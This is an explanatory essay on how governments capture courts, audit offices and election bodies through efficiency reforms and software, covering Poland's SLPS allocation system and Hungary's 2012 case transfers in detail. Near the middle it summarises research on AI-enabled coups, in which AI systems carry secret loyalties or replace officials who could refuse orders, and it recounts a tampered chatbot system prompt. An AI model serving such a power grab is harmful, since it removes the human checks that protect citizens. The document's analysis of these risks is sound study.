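# Efficiency and automation as a route to government control of independent institutions

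## What is executive capture, and what does automation have to do with it?

Executive capture happens when the sitting government gains effective control over the decisions of a court, election commission, central bank or audit office, while that body still formally exists. Governments have often justified changes to such bodies by citing speed, lower cost or modern technology, and their opponents have often replied that efficiency was a cover for control.

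A Polish lawsuit shows how technical the dispute can get. In February 2025 the regional court in Warsaw asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether a bench is an independent tribunal if one of its judges got the case through SLPS, a program the justice minister had developed to draw judges at random. Nobody on the bench could inspect the source code, according to the questions in EUR-Lex's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sąd Okręgowy w Warszawie* (2025). In October 2026 the Court of Justice answered that such a bench is independent, at least where the previous judge had asked to give up the case. It added that the system should run on transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorised interference, according to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026).

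### What independence consists of

An elected government normally gives orders to the public bodies under it, and voters hold it responsible for the results. States make exceptions where the government has a stake in the decision. A ministry that is party to a lawsuit cares who judges it, and a governing party cares who may vote. Ministers care what an audit office, which examines public spending and reports to parliament or the public, finds in their accounts. Central banks are also an exception, since cheap credit is popular just before an election.

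In *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele argues that democracy is more than a single election, because voters must be able to keep choosing and removing their leaders. A constitution may therefore frustrate today's majority for the sake of later ones, which requires, among other things, independent courts and neutral election officials. This is her answer to the objection that unelected officials should not be able to frustrate a government that people chose.

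European Union law defines a court's independence fairly precisely. The Court of Justice restated the definition in July 2026, in a case about disciplinary bans on two Juventus football officials. Verwaltungsrichter:innen-Vereinigung's *EuGH* (2026), published by Austria's association of administrative judges, summarises the ruling. A court must work with full autonomy and have no superior or instructions from anyone. The rules on judges' status must also block indirect influence that could steer their decisions. Judges must keep the same distance from each party and have no interest in the outcome beyond applying the law. The protection covers pressure from any outside body, including sports federations.

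An institution's independence depends on who controls some fairly mundane things, beginning with appointment and tenure. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo (2016) gives Turkey as an example in *On Democratic Backsliding*. A 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law then let the justice minister appoint members of the council that governs judges and control the board that disciplines them. Within six months, more than three thousand judges had lost their posts.

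Money is a less visible means of control, and it works on individuals as well as on whole budgets. *Schrödinger's Judiciary*, by the legal scholar Attila Vincze (2024), describes how the presidents of Hungary's regional courts earned far more than ordinary judges and often received targeted bonuses. The bonuses came through the head of the National Judicial Office (NJO), which has administered the courts since 2012, and the court presidents answered to almost nobody else. Control over staff matters for a similar reason, because even a judge with fully secure tenure depends on whoever hires the clerks and, increasingly, on whoever runs the computers.

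Another element is the agenda, meaning which matters the institution takes up and who inside it handles them. In a court this includes case allocation, the procedure for deciding which judge or panel hears a case. Hungary's Constitutional Court never had automatic allocation. Its president assigned the cases and, according to Vincze, often kept the most delicate ones.

The last item is information. Auditors cannot do their work without access to the books, and the Warsaw judges could not examine the program that had chosen the members of their own panel.

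Constitutions tend to regulate appointments and tenure in some detail, and changes to those provisions make news. Allocation rules, database access and software contracts are handled at a much lower legal level, often in ministerial regulations. A government that wanted influence without a public fight would have reason to seek it there first.

### Capture, pretext and two theories of how it happens

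An executive (the president or prime minister, the ministers and the agencies that take their orders) can capture the courts without controlling every decision. Vincze argues that only a few kinds of case matter politically: election disputes, referendums, public procurement and access to government information. The executive can leave everything else to independent judges, and it gains by doing so because ordinary litigants then see courts that work. In his account of Hungary up to early 2024, the executive needed only loyal people in a handful of posts and dull technical rules that each had a legitimate purpose. For instance, courts published a plan for allocating cases in the coming year but could depart from it for illness, caseload or the transfer of a judge.

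His evidence is much stronger for the loopholes, which are written into the statutes, than for the claim that court leaders used them to steer sensitive cases, which is an allegation he finds plausible. But if he is right about the structure, average figures on delay or workload cannot settle whether capture has happened, because they mostly reflect cases that nobody tried to influence.

A pretext is a stated reason for a measure that differs from its makers' real reason. In the standard American example, President Franklin Roosevelt proposed in 1937 to add a justice to the Supreme Court for every sitting justice over seventy, after the court had repeatedly struck down parts of the New Deal. Scheppele recounts that Roosevelt presented the plan as a way to keep an ageing court vigorous, when his aim was to change how it ruled. Congress rejected the plan.

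Courts can also use pretexts to avoid automation. Some Hungarian courts kept assigning cases by hand, saying that only a few judges had the expertise for certain kinds of dispute. Vincze calls this a pretext for preserving the influence of court presidents.

One of the two dominant academic theories of how elected governments get this far is Bermeo's "executive aggrandizement". Elected leaders "weaken checks on executive power one by one", through changes that make it harder for opponents to challenge what the executive wants. Unlike a coup, this happens slowly and leaves the same leaders in power. Its defining feature is that each change is made legally, by a vote or by the decree of a freely elected official, so the government can claim a mandate for it. Her cases include Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey, Rafael Correa in Ecuador, Abdoulaye Wade in Senegal and Viktor Yanukovych in Ukraine,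 and she says such leaders come in "varied ideological hues".

Bermeo also acknowledges that executive capture is hard to identify. Established democracies change their election and communications laws all the time, so a change is not proof of capture by itself. Some of the institutions under attack do shelter corrupt politicians. And people can weaken existing institutions because they want a more inclusive democracy, as indigenous movements in the Andes did. She adds that changes to electoral commissions or voter registration may be too arcane to prompt street protests. The same is probably true of changes to software settings.

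Scheppele took the term "autocratic legalism" from Javier Corrales's work on Hugo Chávez's Venezuela and narrowed it. Corrales meant the use, abuse and deliberate non-use of law, while Scheppele stresses the making of new law, in which a leader with an electoral mandate rewrites statutes or the constitution to serve an illiberal agenda. The warning sign is a sustained attack on the institutions meant to check that leader. She applies the term to both left and right. Chávez designed election rules that turned 60 percent of the vote into 95 percent of the seats in a constitution-writing assembly, and Viktor Orbán used a two-thirds majority in parliament to rewrite Hungary's constitution. Her later article in *Rights into Structures* (Scheppele 2025) adds that such leaders consolidate power by attacking checks and balances, whereas last century's authoritarians relied on mass violations of rights.

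Her most useful example here concerns court capacity. Erdoğan and then Orbán enlarged their constitutional courts, and at the same time each widened the court's jurisdiction so that it would receive many more cases and need more judges. Critics could not tell whether the governments were packing the courts or giving overloaded courts the resources they needed. Since both governments chose the new judges, adding capacity also increased their control over the courts.

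Governments commonly answer these objections by saying that other democracies have the same rule. Poland's government said this about its judicial laws in 2017, and Scheppele grants that the comparison was partly right, since Germany's justice minister also presides over appointments to most of the high courts. But the German process involves extensive consultation, and the Polish version had no such safeguards. A comparison with another democracy is therefore useful only if it also covers the surrounding rules.

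The two theories differ on motive. Bermeo's test is mostly about what happens to the checks and by what means, so even a well-meant reform counts if it weakens a check. Scheppele's test depends on purpose. For her, anyone who pursues an overreaching ambition by legal means is an autocratic legalist, even if the attempt fails.

Both theories are also about whole regimes, whereas executive capture concerns one institution and can happen in a country whose democracy is otherwise healthy.

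### Three kinds of technology

Automation means having software do a task that officials used to do. The word covers very different things, which people regularly confuse. CADE's *Court of Justice of the EU faces landmark question* described SLPS as powered by AI, although SLPS is a random draw. The Warsaw court had itself cited the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act in its questions to the Court of Justice, but EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* points out that a random number generator is "not obviously an AI system".

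Fixed-rule software applies written instructions to data. For example, a program might flag every voter whose name and birth date appear on a list of deaths. The same input always gives the same output, so an outsider who has the rule and the data can rerun the check. A system is verifiable if outsiders can use published information to confirm that it produced the result its rules require. Whoever writes the matching rule and chooses the list controls the software.

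Assigning cases by random draw is a recognised safeguard against steering them to friendly judges, but the odds still depend on which judges are in the draw. Suppose ten judges are eligible for a case and a ministry would be glad to see either of two of them. A fair draw picks one of the two 20 percent of the time. If five of the other eight are removed, citing leave or workload, the figure rises to 40 percent, though the draw is still random. The settings that determine these odds, such as the list of eligible judges, their workload weights and their exclusions, are called parameters. A litigant who sees only the chosen name cannot tell whether the draw was rigged or the list trimmed without the code and the records behind it.

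AI systems infer their outputs from data or from a trained model, and in public institutions they mostly score, draft or recommend. Nobody can write out the rule that such a system follows, and an update to the model can change its advice overnight. An official still signs the decision, and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act relies heavily on that safeguard. Under its preamble, AI tools may support judges, but the final decision must remain a human activity. How much protection this gives depends on the conditions in which officials work. A judge who has to justify every departure from a recommendation, but never has to justify following one, has a reason to follow it.

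Most of the good evidence on capture concerns fixed rules, random draws or no software at all. Applying findings about one kind of case to another requires an argument.

### The claim in two forms

The claim that automation threatens independent institutions can mean two things. In its weak form, it means that a government uses efficiency as an excuse for taking control. The government does this by ordinary legal means, such as new appointments or new powers, while talking about backlogs or digital government. Technology may play little or no part, as in Roosevelt's plan. Few people who study the subject doubt that this happens, but they disagree about which cases qualify.

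In the strong form, the software itself transfers control, because a program now makes a choice that an official inside the institution used to make, and someone in the executive can change its settings. The law on appointments and tenure may be unchanged. Poland's justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, made an allegation of this sort in October 2025 about SLPS, which judges had nicknamed the "ziobrolotek", a lottery named after Zbigniew Ziobro, the minister who introduced it. According to 300polityka's *Żurek* (2025), he said that one person in the ministry could determine which case went to whom, and he attributed this to IT specialists. This is thin evidence, since it comes from a politician relaying unnamed experts about a rival's project. Confirming it would take proof that someone in the ministry had that access, and logs showing whether anyone used it.

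Efficiency can be a pretext for taking control without the attempt succeeding. Roosevelt's rationale was a pretext, but control of the court didn't change because Congress blocked his plan. Control can also shift without any bad faith. For example, a justice ministry might build a case system for courts that have no technical staff because nobody else will. The system could reduce the backlog, but ten years later only ministry employees might be able to edit the list of eligible judges, and a new minister could use that access to influence the courts.

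Motive and effect need separate evidence, because a sincere minister's reform can still shift control, and proof of pretext does not establish that control moved. Evidence of motive includes drafts, timing, whether the government had data on the problem it named, and how it treated cheaper alternatives that would have left control unchanged. Legal tests for pretext address motive. Evidence of effect includes who could decide what before and after the change, who can alter the system's parameters, and whether an outsider can check them.

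The same questions apply to Żurek's own remedy. He proposed that the SLPS software go on drawing the judge who leads each case, while the head of the relevant court department selects the other two panel members under a set procedure. A named person inside the court would then choose two of the three judges, instead of software that he says the ministry could manipulate. Whether the panel would be more independent depends on who appoints department heads and how much choice the procedure leaves them.

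## How can new software move control from an institution to the government?

Żurek's remedy for SLPS would prevent anyone who can edit the program from choosing two panel members. Control over settings is the most obvious way for new software to shift power from an independent institution to the executive, but there are at least six others. Most need only ordinary databases and office programs, and one needs no working software.

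### The ministry owns the system

Suppose a justice ministry runs the program that assigns cases to judges in all the country's courts, and a ministry employee raises the workload weight of pending tax cases. Judges who already have several of these cases now count as having a full caseload, so the program excludes them from the draw for the next big tax dispute. The law has not changed, and the court presidents may not notice.

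Poland's justice ministry has owned SLPS, the software that assigns cases to judges, since 2018. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, reports in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025) that in the Warsaw dispute, a single SLPS draw gave 56 cases to one judge and few or none to others. A bug, badly chosen weights or deliberate interference could each produce that result. The ministry's ownership is documented, but its use of SLPS to steer a case is still an allegation.

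Popotas (2026) argues in *AI and Judicial Independence* that an executive that manages court data, picks the training material for the court's AI or designs its algorithms would cast doubt on the court's autonomy, even if it never interfered in a case. He also argues that the technicians who run AI in courts need as much protection from pressure as judges do. This is an opinion article and gives no example of such pressure, but the point about technicians applies to any software, because a ministry employee who maintains a court's system reports to a boss in the ministry.

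### Data pass to the executive

If an audit office moves its working files to a government cloud to save money, the auditors keep all their legal powers. But the ministry that runs the cloud can see which contracts they are examining months before any report appears, which gives the officials under examination time to prepare. Similarly, an election commission needs the interior ministry's help to correct even a single entry in the voter register if the ministry holds the only master copy.

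Executives can collect data quickly. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the team behind that year's US efficiency drive, was running sensitive data from government systems through AI programs to look for savings. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders discuss the report in *AI and Civil Service Purges*, published on Schneier on Security. But most of the agencies concerned already answered to the president, so the case is poor evidence about bodies that the law shields from him.

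Satterthwaite's warning about data mostly concerns companies. A state that lets a supplier own court records may have to pay indefinitely for access to them.

### Software replaces staff who could refuse

Suppose an election commission employs two hundred clerks to rule on challenged registrations, and a minister wants them to reject students who vote where they study. He would need most of the clerks to comply, and one of them would probably tell a newspaper. If the commission replaces the clerks with an AI system that a ministry contractor maintains, he only needs the contractor to edit a paragraph of the system's instructions.

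Schneier and Sanders make this argument about civil servants in general, whose numbers and long service act as "ballast" against sudden change. Changing an AI system's instructions is far easier than replacing tens of thousands of people. They say that changing a single prompt could redirect a welfare programme to favour one group. They accept that such rapid change could also help a newly elected government do what its voters asked for, so the mechanism is hard to judge from the technology alone.

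Replacing staff with software removes people who might refuse orders or expose abuses. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists several reasons why officials sometimes refuse orders. American law protects federal employees who will not break the law, those who do break it may face prosecution under a later president, and people have consciences and political views of their own. An AI system has none of these incentives by default. It will not leak either, because its builders have to make it guard government secrets. The paper notes that leaks and whistleblowers exposed the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib.

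This mechanism remains a prediction. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI had not yet transformed how the US executive branch works, whether because of technical limits, bureaucratic inertia or something else. They expect the change to come "sooner or later", in this administration or a future one.

### Targets reward conformity

Suppose a judicial council buys a program that suggests an outcome for each case and reports how often each judge departs from the suggestion. Nobody punishes departures, but the figure appears in the annual review, which the promotions committee reads. A judge who has a heavy caseload and hopes to be promoted to a higher court will depart less often, and whoever tunes the suggestions will have some influence over the rulings.

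China is the documented case. Satterthwaite reports that AI tools there monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, that the stated aim is standardisation, and that judges have an incentive to conform to the model's output. She is more cautious about the political effect, writing that such systems "may" increase oversight and rein in judges' autonomy.

Pay and legal risk can also move control from judges to the government. Popotas mentions reforms that tie judges' pay to performance, and he describes a trap in holding judges liable for decisions they make with AI. A judge who fears a lawsuit may follow the machine's recommendation because it is easier to defend. A ministry could rank judges by speed or reversal rate with a spreadsheet, but AI would also let it score the content of every ruling, which would otherwise take a large staff of lawyers.

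### Software narrows what officials see

An audit office receives 400,000 invoices a year and has time to examine 500. It buys an AI tool that ranks them by risk. After an update, the tool gives less weight to invoices for emergency contracts awarded without a tender, and those invoices drop out of the top 500. Auditors may still open any invoice, but in practice they examine the ones the tool ranks highest.

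Software can also move control more directly, by recommending decisions. People tend to accept a machine's suggestions without much scrutiny, a habit known as automation bias. Satterthwaite gives two reasons to doubt that human review corrects it. A judge cannot look inside an opaque model to see whether bad data shaped its output, and a judge who redoes the work to check it loses the time the tool was supposed to save. She also repeats UNESCO's worry that judges will start using their written reasons to justify rejecting the system's result instead of explaining their own decision.

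She uses the term "epistemic capture" for a slower process, in which a supposedly neutral tool replaces judges' own ways of reasoning. She worries most about cases where state actors who want to control judges dominate the tools, though private tools also reflect their makers' preferences.

It takes little effort to change what an AI model tells its users. In May 2025 Grok, the commercial chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering questions about baseball and other unrelated topics with claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Someone had altered its system prompt, the hidden standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. Eryk Salvaggio (2025), in *Musk, AI, and the Weaponization of 'Administrative Error'*, points out that people noticed only because the change was clumsy. A small shift in how a court tool summarises asylum claims would be much harder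 to spot.

Apart from the Chinese monitoring tools, Satterthwaite gives no example of a government deliberately steering judges through software recommendations. Many tools also reach courts without any government plan. In a 2023 UNESCO survey she cites, up to 44 percent of judicial staff had used AI for work, but only 9 percent said their organisation had issued guidelines.

### "AI can do it"

A parliament is debating whether to close an anti-corruption agency with three hundred staff. The minister announces that an AI model will screen politicians' asset declarations at a tenth of the cost, and members start debating the model's accuracy instead. A year later the staff have gone, the pilot of the model has stalled, and nobody is reading the declarations.

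In *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (February 2025), the researcher and artist Salvaggio calls AI "a technology for manufacturing excuses". Salvaggio argues that once someone has said AI can do a job, people ask how it would do the job instead of whether the job should be cut. The system only has to seem like a plausible replacement for human officials until they are removed, taking their knowledge of the institution with them. If the system then fails, its builders benefit because nobody else can repair it.

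His evidence comes from the first weeks of DOGE, when Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who headed the government's technology services, told staff that a shrinking government was a "huge opportunity for technology and automation". Shedd's remark is good evidence that the cuts came before the tools, but weaker evidence that the tools were an excuse, since a sincere believer in automation might say the same thing.

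Salvaggio also assumed that AI was unfit for government work and would inevitably fail. Better models are most likely to weaken this part of his argument, which is why he tells opponents not to rely on technical limits. If the replacement works, the excuse for it turns out to be true, but his other question about who controls it remains.

An older British case had the same structure without AI. In 2010 the Communities Secretary, Eric Pickles, announced plans to disband the Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of English councils. According to the government's press release, *Eric Pickles to disband Audit Commission*, private and other audit firms would compete for the work, and "an army of armchair auditors", local people with access to spending data, would hold councils to account. In a later ministerial statement, *Local audit*, the government put the savings at £1.35 billion over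 ten years. English councils later built up a large backlog of unaudited accounts, which ministers cleared by imposing statutory deadlines. The first deadline, in December 2024, covered every year up to 2022–23. The government's page on *Local audit reform* now refers to "rebuilding" assurance, which implies that much of it had been lost.

The backlog may have had other causes, so it does not prove that abolition was a mistake. The closure was not executive capture either, because the commission dealt with local bodies and ministers were not escaping their own auditor. Pickles argued that the commission had itself become a "creature of the Whitehall state". The case shows that a government can close a watchdog long before anyone knows whether its replacement will do the job. A government gains something different from closing a watchdog than from capturing one, because a closed watchdog makes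 no decisions that the government could influence.

### The institution cannot leave its supplier

An election commission runs its results website on the government's shared IT service. When it asks to publish results for each polling station, the IT office says the change will take eighteen months, which is too late for the election. The office may just be busy, but the commission cannot move elsewhere because no other system can read its records.

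The International Criminal Court in The Hague has had a dispute of this kind with a foreign government over ordinary office software. The court relies heavily on American IT companies, and the Trump administration imposed sanctions on its staff. JusticeInfo recounts that the prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss service, as the Associated Press reported in May 2025. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. His denial covers services to the court as a whole, so it doesn't settle who disconnected Khan's account. The court has since decided to replace Microsoft's programs on its workstations with OpenDesk, a German alternative, according to heise online's *International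 Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*, which cites the newspaper Handelsblatt.

Dependence on a supplier is well documented, and so is at least one institution's fear of it, but there is no sign that this dependence changed a ruling. Satterthwaite thinks AI could make the problem worse because few companies sell the tools, and those companies often treat how they built them as a trade secret.

### Why some writers see a new danger

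Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and former Justice Department lawyer, makes the most developed argument that AI changes the situation. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) starts from the unitary executive theory, under which the US Constitution requires the president to control everyone who exercises executive power. Rozenshtein thinks the real limits on that control have always been practical. Nearly three million people work for the executive branch, and even a diligent president can follow perhaps twenty or thirty issues. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a general used to obedience, would give orders from the Oval Office "and nothing will happen".

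Rozenshtein argues that AI could remove this limit by acting as the president's "cognitive proxy". Developers would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, and agencies would use it to check every memo and draft rule for agreement with the president's wishes. The model could also produce a presidential view on matters that no president has ever thought about, such as the labelling of organic food. Staff could periodically show the president a sample of its answers to keep it accurate. The proxy would tighten the president's control over the people who carry out the government's work, but Rozenshtein also describes four mechanisms that would expand what a president can do: permanent emergency powers, automated enforcement of every law, mass government messaging, and secret military systems that work too fast for oversight.

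His one real example of the proxy mechanism is that DOGE used Meta's language model Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to its emails. He infers the step from sorting replies to scoring loyalty. He says his argument is forward-looking, although he believes current technology is nearly sufficient. He also favours using AI in government. In a reply on the proxy idea, DiNapoli (2026) considers how a model centred on the Oval Office would affect presidential records as well as decisions.

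Rozenshtein writes about the executive's own workforce, so the argument applies to independent institutions only indirectly. An audit office learns a great deal from officials who answer its questions honestly or tip it off, and courts depend on officials to carry out their orders. A government could weaken both institutions just by replacing the officials they deal with.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published by the research group Forethought, goes much further. It argues that people who seize a state have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and civil servants, any of whom can refuse, and that AI systems able to do those jobs would end that dependence. Leaders could staff the state with systems loyal only to them, developers could build in secret loyalties, or a small group could keep the most capable systems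 for itself. These are predictions about the violent or illegal seizure of a whole country using very advanced AI. But the central idea also works on a small scale, and replacing the forty clerks of an election office takes much less capable technology than replacing an army.

Satterthwaite makes a more modest claim. Under the heading "techno-capture", she writes that she expects politicians who want to capture courts to try to influence the courts' AI tools. Her evidence is the Chinese example and the worries of judges from many countries, so her report is better evidence of what judges fear than of what governments have done. She also takes the benefits seriously. Brazil has more than 80 million cases awaiting judgment, and its Supreme Court uses a system called VICTOR to do an admissibility check in seconds that takes a person 44 minutes. She writes that many people think the risk of such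 tools is worth taking there.

### Do captors need software?

The history of capture suggests that governments don't need new software to take control of institutions. According to Bermeo and Vincze, the governments of Turkey and Hungary did so through appointments, dismissals and procedural rules. A government that chooses the judges has little reason to rig the assignment of cases among them.

Even the Warsaw case partly supports this objection. Before SLPS drew a new judge, an internal body of the court had taken the cases away from the previous judge. In March 2026 Advocate General Spielmann, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, found the fault in rules that let such a body withdraw cases without set criteria or stated reasons. He did not object to a random draw, provided it had safeguards. But in EU Law Radar's view, the software made the harm done by the human decision harder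 to see, because a random draw after an irregular removal "launders the irregularity" by making the result look like chance.

Secrecy is probably the strongest reason to think that software adds to a government's means of control, since a changed parameter may leave no public trace. If someone notices the change, officials can call it an error. Salvaggio describes how the Trump administration attributed a wrongful deportation to an "administrative error" and dismissed invented citations in a health report as "formatting" errors. Officials can say the same about a voter list or a case draw, and because it will often be true, the false claims are hard to identify.

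Software also reduces the number of people who must cooperate. To steer cases by hand in a hundred courts, a minister needs a hundred cooperative court presidents, while a central program may need only one or two people with administrator access. If Vincze is right that only a few kinds of court case matter politically, a government needs few cooperative court presidents in the first place, and software reduces that number only slightly. Software makes the most difference to work like voter registration, where each entry is trivial and a government would have to affect thousands to change a result. O'Keefe and colleagues add that automated action can be over before a court has time to stop it.

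Government control through software can be easier to detect than informal pressure, and it is easier to undo than control through appointments. A well-built system records who changed what and when, while a telephone call from the ministry to a court president leaves no such record. A new government can restore a setting in an afternoon, but judges with secure tenure may sit for decades. However, the new government also inherits access to the system and may find reasons to keep it.

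The clearest proof that software can shift control by itself would be an institution whose decisions moved towards the government's position after it changed software, while its members, budget and legal powers stayed the same. None of the cases above fits. Poland has the right kind of system, but its governments were changing the rules on judges during the same years, so it would be difficult to separate the effect of the software from the effect of those changes.

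## What did Hungary do in the name of faster courts?

Hungary's government reorganised the courts in 2011 and 2012 with almost no new software, relying on statutes, caseload statistics and letters between court presidents. The case therefore shows how the efficiency argument works without new technology. The government promised quicker justice, and the delays it pointed to in Budapest were real.

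### One administrator for every court

In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and a small ally won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution on their own. On 28 November 2011 they passed four acts on courts and prosecutors, according to *Opinion on the Acts of Parliament on Courts, Judges and the Prosecution* (2012) by TASZ, a Hungarian civil-liberties group. The acts abolished a council, made up mostly of judges, that had run the courts since the 1990s, and gave its work to the National Judicial Office (NJO). The Hungarian government's *Parliament has passed amendments to judicial laws* described the aim as the "standardised, reliable and timely operation of the administration of justice".

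The main change was the office of president of the National Judicial Office (NJO). Parliament elected the president by a two-thirds majority for nine years, from among judges with at least five years' service. Hungarian officials told the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers, that the NJO was simply the organisation that worked under its president. The first president was Tünde Handó, a labour-court judge whose husband, József Szájer, was a Fidesz member of the European Parliament.

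Panels of judges ranked the applicants for each judicial post. Handó could pass over the top applicant and propose the second or third, and no court could review her choice. She also appointed the presidents of the regional and appeal courts, even when the judges objected. When her nine-year term ended, she would stay in office until parliament agreed on a successor, so one-third of its members could keep her there indefinitely.

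A National Judicial Council, made up of judges, was supposed to supervise her, but at first it could do little more than give opinions. Its presidency rotated every six months and its members served only one term. The Venice Commission learned that a trial judge from the countryside might chair it while handling a normal caseload.

On paper, none of this gave the executive control. The government later argued in Strasbourg that the NJO president acted as head of the judiciary and took no orders from ministers. But the Venice Commission had said in March 2012 that an official elected by parliament is not an organ of judicial self-government, even if only judges may hold the post. The governing parties had the two-thirds majority that elected Handó, so any influence the executive had came through her election. Her marriage made people suspicious, but it is not evidence that she took instructions.

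### How a case left Budapest

The most disputed power let the NJO president move a single case from one court to another. Under the rules in force from January 2012, a court president or the chief prosecutor had fifteen days after a case arrived to ask for its transfer. The request had to show, with figures on staff and incoming cases, that the court could not hear the case "within a reasonable time" because of an exceptional workload. The NJO president then had eight days to examine the request and ask the proposed new court whether it could handle the case. In criminal cases she also consulted the chief prosecutor but did not have to consult the defendant. She decided within another eight days, and nobody could appeal her decision.

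*Miracle Europe Kft v. Hungary* (2016), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, describes one case that went through this procedure. In January 2012 a building company sued a university that had backed out of a plan for a new dormitory. The president of the Budapest High Court asked for a transfer because the city's civil judges had far more cases than the national average. Handó checked the Budapest figures, asked the court in Zalaegerszeg, a town in western Hungary, about its staff and facilities, and sent the case there on 16 February. The court dismissed the claim on 5 June, five months after the company sued, so the case was decided quickly, as the government had promised.

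Handó also had good figures on the courts' uneven workloads. The Constitutional Court of Hungary's *Decision 36/2013 (XII. 5.) AB* (2013) records her testimony that Budapest handled most of the country's pending criminal cases and a disproportionate share of the "mega-cases". Some courts had five times as many pending criminal cases as others, and some had seven times as many pending civil cases. She said ten years of attempts to fix this, including changes in the law and a fairer distribution of judges, had failed. The quick remedies were to move judges to the busier courts or cases to the less busy ones.

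Her workload figures showed why some cases needed to leave Budapest, but not why this one should. Every civil case in the building faced the same delay, and the court president chose which ones to offer for transfer. The figures would have been the same whether he chose cases for their size or for their politics.

The transfers were also too few to do much about the backlog in a court with several times the caseload of others. The government told the European Court of Human Rights that there were thirteen in 2011, under earlier rules, and forty-two in 2012. All but one of the requests came from the president of the Budapest High Court, and Handó refused two. The best argument for the system is that moving a few unusually large cases could still free up a good deal of judges' time. But choosing cases by size also means that the transferred cases would tend to be the important ones.

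### What the reviewers held

On 20 December 2011, before the rules took effect, the Constitutional Court struck down an earlier law that let the chief prosecutor choose the court in major criminal cases. It said lawmakers could allow transfers only under clear criteria, set in advance, that left little or no discretion. Ten days later parliament put the transfer power into "transitional provisions" with constitutional rank, which made it harder for the court to strike down.

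The Venice Commission's *Opinion on Act CLXII of 2011* (March 2012) accepted that Hungary needed more efficient courts but objected to the method, because no other Council of Europe member state had given one person such powers with so little accountability. It found that workload statistics could not justify transferring a particular case, because they gave no rule for choosing which case to move. Some Hungarian courts were so small that choosing the court practically meant choosing the judge. Of the first nine cases transferred, one concerned alleged political corruption, and the nine had not gone to the least burdened courts.

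The Commission proposed fairly ordinary remedies: more judges and staff in Budapest, new court districts, and voluntary moves by judges. If cases had to be distributed, it suggested doing so by alphabetical order, by category of case or with a computerised system. Here software would have reduced an official's discretion. Drawing cases at random from those waiting in Budapest would have relieved the court just as well, without letting anyone choose them.

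Parliament amended the laws in July 2012. Handó now needed the National Judicial Council's consent to depart from the ranking of candidates for judgeships, or to appoint a court leader whom the reviewing judges had rejected. Litigants could appeal to the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, against a transfer, and the council could set principles for choosing the receiving court. In September the council decided that only courts with above-average workloads on three measures could ask for transfers.

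The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Cardinal Acts on the Judiciary* (2012), adopted that October, described the amendments as a commendable step and found that they answered most of its earlier remarks. It still called for transfers to stop, because no rules governed how court presidents chose which cases to send away. By then Handó had moved thirty-three cases, twenty-five of them commercial and five criminal. She told the Commission she intended to transfer all "key" cases, which in civil law meant claims above 400 million forints. The Commission answered that these were the least suitable, since small courts often lacked the expertise and high-profile cases most needed the judge designated by law. It again suggested selecting cases openly and at random. Hungarian officials said that objective criteria were impossible and that only the president of the overloaded court could decide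 which cases to transfer.

Someone could surely have written a rule for which cases to move, such as a minimum claim value that Handó applied to every case without exception. Officials may sincerely have thought that any fixed rule would move the wrong cases, but their answer left the choice with the people whose discretion was in dispute.

In December 2012 the Constitutional Court annulled the transitional provisions. The government later said it had always meant transfers to be temporary, and no case was moved after February 2013. Yet in April 2013 parliament wrote the power to transfer cases into the main text of the constitution, without the earlier wording that limited it to the period until caseloads were balanced. After more international criticism, parliament repealed the statute in August and the constitutional clause in October.

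Fourteen defendants in criminal cases complained to the Constitutional Court, which ruled for them in December 2013. In decision 36/2013, it held that everyone has a right to a "lawful judge", meaning a judge assigned in advance under general rules. The 2012 law called case transfers exceptional but set no criteria for them, so the choice lay entirely with the NJO president, Handó. She said she had followed internal criteria, but she published them only after the disputed transfers. The court held that they could not make up for the gap in the law.

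It added two arguments that apply beyond Hungary. First, the right to a timely trial belongs to the defendant, so the state cannot use it to transfer his case against his will. Second, supporters of the law had cited English, French, Danish and Dutch models, but in each of those countries the rules moved whole categories of cases, the accused could appeal, or judges took part in the decision. The Constitutional Court had split seven to seven, and its president's vote settled the matter.

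The ruling changed little for people whose cases had already moved. The day after the ruling, the NJO president said in a press release that it did not affect them, according to a Strasbourg text that Lexploria reproduces. In April 2014 the Kúria left one criminal case with the court she had chosen because it had already started the trial. A government that loses in court can therefore still keep most of the results if the ruling comes late enough.

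In January 2016 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously ruled for the building company. The judges accepted that a state may reorganise its courts' work to avoid delay if it uses verifiable criteria and does not single out particular cases. But this transfer was an individual decision about one file, and there was no ascertainable reason for choosing it. This allowed speculation about political influence, even though the judge in Zalaegerszeg got the case under that court's normal rules. A later appeal could not repair the defect, because the transfer had also determined which appeal court would hear the case.

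The company had claimed more than €36 million but received €6,000 plus costs, because the court saw no causal link between the violation and the money the company had lost. None of the reviewers found that Handó or the Budapest court president had transferred a case to obtain a particular result, but they condemned a system in which someone could do so without leaving evidence.

### Retiring a tenth of the judges

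While the government was moving cases because Budapest had too few judges, it was also dismissing judges. The new laws cut their compulsory retirement age from 70 to 62 within a year. Judges who had already turned 62 had to leave by the end of June 2012, and those who turned 62 during 2012 had to leave by December. The Venice Commission put the dismissals at about ten per cent of all Hungarian judges. Many were court presidents or sat in the higher courts, and the NJO president had a large say in who replaced them.

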